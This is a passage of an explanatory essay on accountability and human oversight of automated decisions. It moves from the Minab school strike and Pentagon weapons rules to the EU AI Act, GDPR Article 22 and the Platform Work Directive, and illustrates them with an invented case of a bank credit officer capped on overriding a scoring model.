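Commanders who approved the target themselves are in a different position, because a court can judge them on what they personally knew and did. CNN's report concerns such commanders, who had the authority to delay the strike and had reportedly received the warning. They therefore met the conditions of control and knowledge far better than the captain did.

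### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it must compensate victims when those forces break the law of war, even if nobody has identified a guilty officer. This is the strongest answer to the worry that nobody is responsible when machines are used, because the captain's ignorance and the division of work between agencies do not excuse the United States.

The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a useful precedent. The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the three people killed, and agreed to pay another $28 million for the embassy building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Iran has less chance of a similar settlement while it is at war with the United States, and it would struggle to get a court order because the United States does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International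 Court of Justice.

States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations. An officer from outside Central Command led the Minab inquiry and submitted initial findings in April. Cohen reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see details from the interviews. By early July, nobody had ordered the detailed DIA review that normally follows a significant strike. A US official said the independent inquiry replaced that review and the delay reflected failures going back years.

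Some of CNN's sources suspected another motive. The previous summer, a DIA review had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. An analyst who saw this would have some reason to keep quiet about a mistake.

Lawmakers demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the report had been almost finished for months but that the Pentagon would not release it until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Six days after the elections, the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing. There is no public sign that it has released the report or punished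 anyone.

### Rules written for weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or require that a person have time to check the evidence, so the captain could satisfy such a requirement just by clicking. The directive is also about weapons, while Maven recommends a target and a person orders the strike, so it does not clearly cover the steps in which the school's old label became an approved target.

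The same gap may appear in any new international rules. After 13 years of talks, governments agreed at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years to produce a text and left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement.

Those talks have focused on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Rules on such weapons would probably not cover a decision aid that leaves the final order to a person, even if that person could check very little. Negotiators could still write requirements that cover systems like Maven, such as showing the age and source of the data behind each target. Existing law already applies to every strike that Maven supports, and the duty to verify targets would have protected the school if commanders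 had followed it.

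## European rules on human oversight and the right to overrule

The European Union has laws on human oversight of civilian software. The 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to overrule AI systems used for sensitive purposes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement. The Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, protects staff from punishment when they overrule an automated decision.

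An invented case shows what these laws would change. Clara, a credit officer at a bank in Vienna, decides 500 loan applications a month with the help of a scoring model bought from a supplier. The bank lets its officers override the model's recommendations in no more than 2% of cases, which gives Clara ten overrides a month, and it formally warns anyone who uses more. By the 20th she has used all ten. The model then recommends refusing a loan to a man whose file wrongly includes his brother's unpaid debts. Clara notices the mistake but refuses the loan.

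### What the supplier must build

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for assessing credit and screening job applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to reject or reverse its output "in any particular situation". Suppliers need to enable this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so how much they must do is open to dispute.

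Article 14 also requires the supplier to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the supplier, although the employer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. They also fear that suppliers will treat it as a duty to put a warning in the manual, and argue that the law should require measures that work. But a supplier could also push too hard against the bias and encourage people to reject good advice, which would harm the employer and the people it makes decisions about.

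A warning about automation bias would not help Clara, because she knows the recommendation is wrong. If the software lets her reject it, the supplier has probably complied with Article 14, because the bank imposed the limit.

The rules are stricter for software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This protects against one careless reviewer, though two people looking at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. Governments can waive the requirement if they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, where mistakes can be very serious.

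### What the employer must provide

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system has its own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Clara loses her authority over the model after her tenth override, so the bank's limit appears to break this rule.

Article 26 preserves the bank's freedom to organise its own resources for carrying out the oversight measures the supplier has specified. The bank might cite this freedom to defend its limit, but a limit that stops Clara from correcting an obvious error obstructs those measures. If the supplier's instructions require that officers be free to reject any recommendation, the bank is also breaking a separate duty to follow them. No court has yet ruled on a limit like this.

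The outcome would be less certain if the bank had no written limit but paid a bonus to officers who agreed with the model. Article 26 does not define authority, and DLA Piper notes that employers control many things that affect it, including reviewers' time and how their productivity is measured. A bonus for agreement could deter Clara from overruling the model as effectively as a warning. Some companies seem to interpret their duty much more narrowly. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume that is enough.

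Automation bias would be hard to prove in court. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that it can rarely be shown from a single decision, and that often nobody can establish what the right decision would have been. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, including how long each decision took. A written limit on overrides is much easier to prove. Even an unwritten limit might show up in the system's automatic logs, which employers must keep, usually for at least six months. If the logs record overrides, they might show that Clara's stop at ten every month.

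### Later dates and a military exclusion

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment, so Clara's bank is not yet breaking the AI Act.

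The bank may not be breaking the Act in 2028 either, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The bank could keep both its old model and its limit, and would have a reason not to replace the model with a better one. Once the rules apply, an employer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the compliance company Standard Intelligence.

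The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and the Act gives officers who use it for military purposes no right to reject its suggestions. Their protection has to come from the law of war and their own armed forces' rules. The exclusion depends on how people use the software, so it would not cover a police force using the same product to find suspects.

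### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so it could help Clara's applicant now. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

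Under guidance European regulators issued in 2018, a company can't escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone sign each one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view of Uber, finding that its staff played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred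 the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

The ruling closed a gap in accountability. Without it, SCHUFA could have said that it had made no decision, and the lender could have said that it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Clara's bank runs the model itself, so the main question is whether her part in the decision was real. Because of the limit on overrides, at least 98% of her decisions match the model's recommendations. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, that figure alone would not show whether her part was real. But this applicant was refused only because the model recommended it and Clara had no overrides left, so a court would probably treat his refusal as automated.

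The bank could still argue that it needed to automate the decision in order to offer loans. It would then have to give the man a genuine review if he asked for one. Sending his complaint back to Clara before the end of the month would not be enough, because she still could not change the result. The bank would need a reviewer who was not bound by the limit.

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, and the brother's debts should never have been in the file. The bank is responsible for both failures, and may owe the man compensation, because it decides how and why to use his data. Clara does not owe him compensation under the GDPR for following her employer's instructions. But she bears some moral responsibility, since she knew about the mistake and could at least have reported it to her manager. The manager who set the limit bears more, because the limit was bound to produce cases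 like this one.

### What the applicant can find out

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

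Clara's bank might therefore have to tell the man that the model counted €8,000 of unpaid debt, and that he would have qualified without it. He would see the mistake immediately because he has never owed that money. People affected by a decision often have information that neither the model nor the reviewer has, so explaining the result to them can be a better check than adding another reviewer.

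This right applies only to automated decisions. If the bank abolished its limit and gave Clara real discretion, her decisions might no longer count as automated, and applicants could lose their right to an explanation. A new EU directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, largely solves this problem for loans. It entitles borrowers to an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision.

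### Protection from punishment

The Platform Work Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), expressly forbids employers to punish someone for overruling a machine, which none of the rules above does. Under Article 10, companies that organise work through apps must employ enough people to oversee their automated systems, and give them the training and authority to override decisions. The companies may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these people for doing their job.

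The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a company cannot avoid it by having a person approve the software's recommendation. Only a person may suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand written reasons and a review, and the company must reply within two weeks. At least every two years, the company must also evaluate how its automated systems affect workers and involve their representatives in the evaluation.

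Clara gets no protection from this directive because a bank is not a labour platform. If she moved to a delivery company and reviewed decisions to suspend couriers, warning her for an eleventh override would almost certainly be illegal. She might still struggle to prove that a poor appraisal was a punishment. If a courier presents facts suggesting that they were dismissed for using their rights under the directive, the company must generally prove that it had another reason. This rule does not cover the staff who oversee the software.

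The protection also depends on national laws that mostly do not exist yet. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that all but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. Where a state has not adopted such a law, an overseer generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to adopt the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively".

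### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on oversight that people mostly cannot provide. Reviewers often fail to notice a system's errors, and may introduce new ones when they override it. Requiring human oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. It also shifts blame from the officials who chose the system, and the company that sold it, to the person who approved the output.

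Green proposes that agencies must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. He proposes that the public then have a chance to review and approve the plan. His argument is about governments, but it also applies to Clara's bank. The bank can tell customers that a trained officer decides every loan, which is technically true and would reassure people who did not know about the limit.

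The AI Act combines human oversight with requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management for suppliers of high-risk systems. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal particularly with the risks that remain despite these requirements. This is a good answer to the claim that the law accepts a human signature in place of a sound system, but a less convincing prediction of what companies will do. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor warns that organisations may skimp on testing because they expect reviewers to catch any faults.

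The EDPS also sets out a different reply from Johann Laux, who would keep human overseers but design the arrangements on the assumption that they will sometimes be biased, careless or under pressure. Organisations would have to justify using the system, have several people share decisions, rotate overseers and publish the results of their performance tests. People affected could challenge decisions in court. Laux accepts much of Green's criticism, and their proposals are fairly similar. Green would make approval depend on evidence that the oversight works, while Laux puts more emphasis on checking the overseers once they are in place.

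Green's argument is stronger against a rule that merely requires someone to review each decision than against one that gives reviewers authority and protects them from punishment. Even if most reviewers miss most errors, Clara caught this one, and the second kind of rule would have let her correct it. Call screeners in Allegheny County also reduced their tool's racial bias by overriding its mistakes.

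In the evidence on hiring and bail, many managers and judges did worse when they overruled an algorithm. Still, Article 26 has no exception for a bank that can prove its officers' overrides make lending decisions less accurate. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a person to approve every loan. A bank that met the conditions of Article 22 could openly automate routine decisions and give a small team the time and authority to handle doubtful or disputed ones. That would be more honest than having Clara sign 500 decisions when she can change only ten.

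### Do the rules change what reviewers do?

The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, and the Platform Work Directive's deadline has only just passed, so there is almost no direct evidence of their effects. Article 22 has applied for longer, but the court cases provide more evidence about what companies must disclose than about how their staff behave. After losing its case, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. That may be true, but a lender can say this without changing how it makes decisions.

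The most relevant experiment comes from the Commission's researchers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. A third of them worked alone. The others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. They knew which model they had, and the researchers warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

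Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop the generic model from causing discrimination. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. This result is discouraging for any rule that depends on awareness. However, every user of the generic model saw the warning, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done worse without it.

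Automation bias is only one possible explanation. EU Policy Lab (2024), in an early summary of the same study, reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, which suggests that much of the discrimination was their own. Pay may also have influenced their decisions. Participants were paid according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, and the generic model predicted performance more accurately on the researchers' measure (about 92%, versus 85% for the fair model), so rejecting its advice could have lowered their pay. In follow-up discussions, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

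Formal authority to overrule has also failed in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Article 26 would make such a ban much harder to defend, but it would do less about managers who showed subtle disapproval of overrides.

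Regulators could test oversight directly. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners notice them, and the EDPS suggests similar methods for automated decisions. A bank could plant wrong recommendations among Clara's real cases and count how many she corrected. It would have to make sure no customer was affected. If she caught most of them early in the month and almost none after her tenth override, the bank would know that the limit was the problem and that more training would not fix it.

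Because countries are adopting the Platform Work Directive slowly, researchers may also be able to compare how often staff at the same delivery company override the software in countries that have adopted the rules and in countries that have not. Countries that acted early may differ in other ways, so it would be better to compare override rates within each country before and after its law changed. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029, but it will have little data to compare unless companies start recording overrides now.
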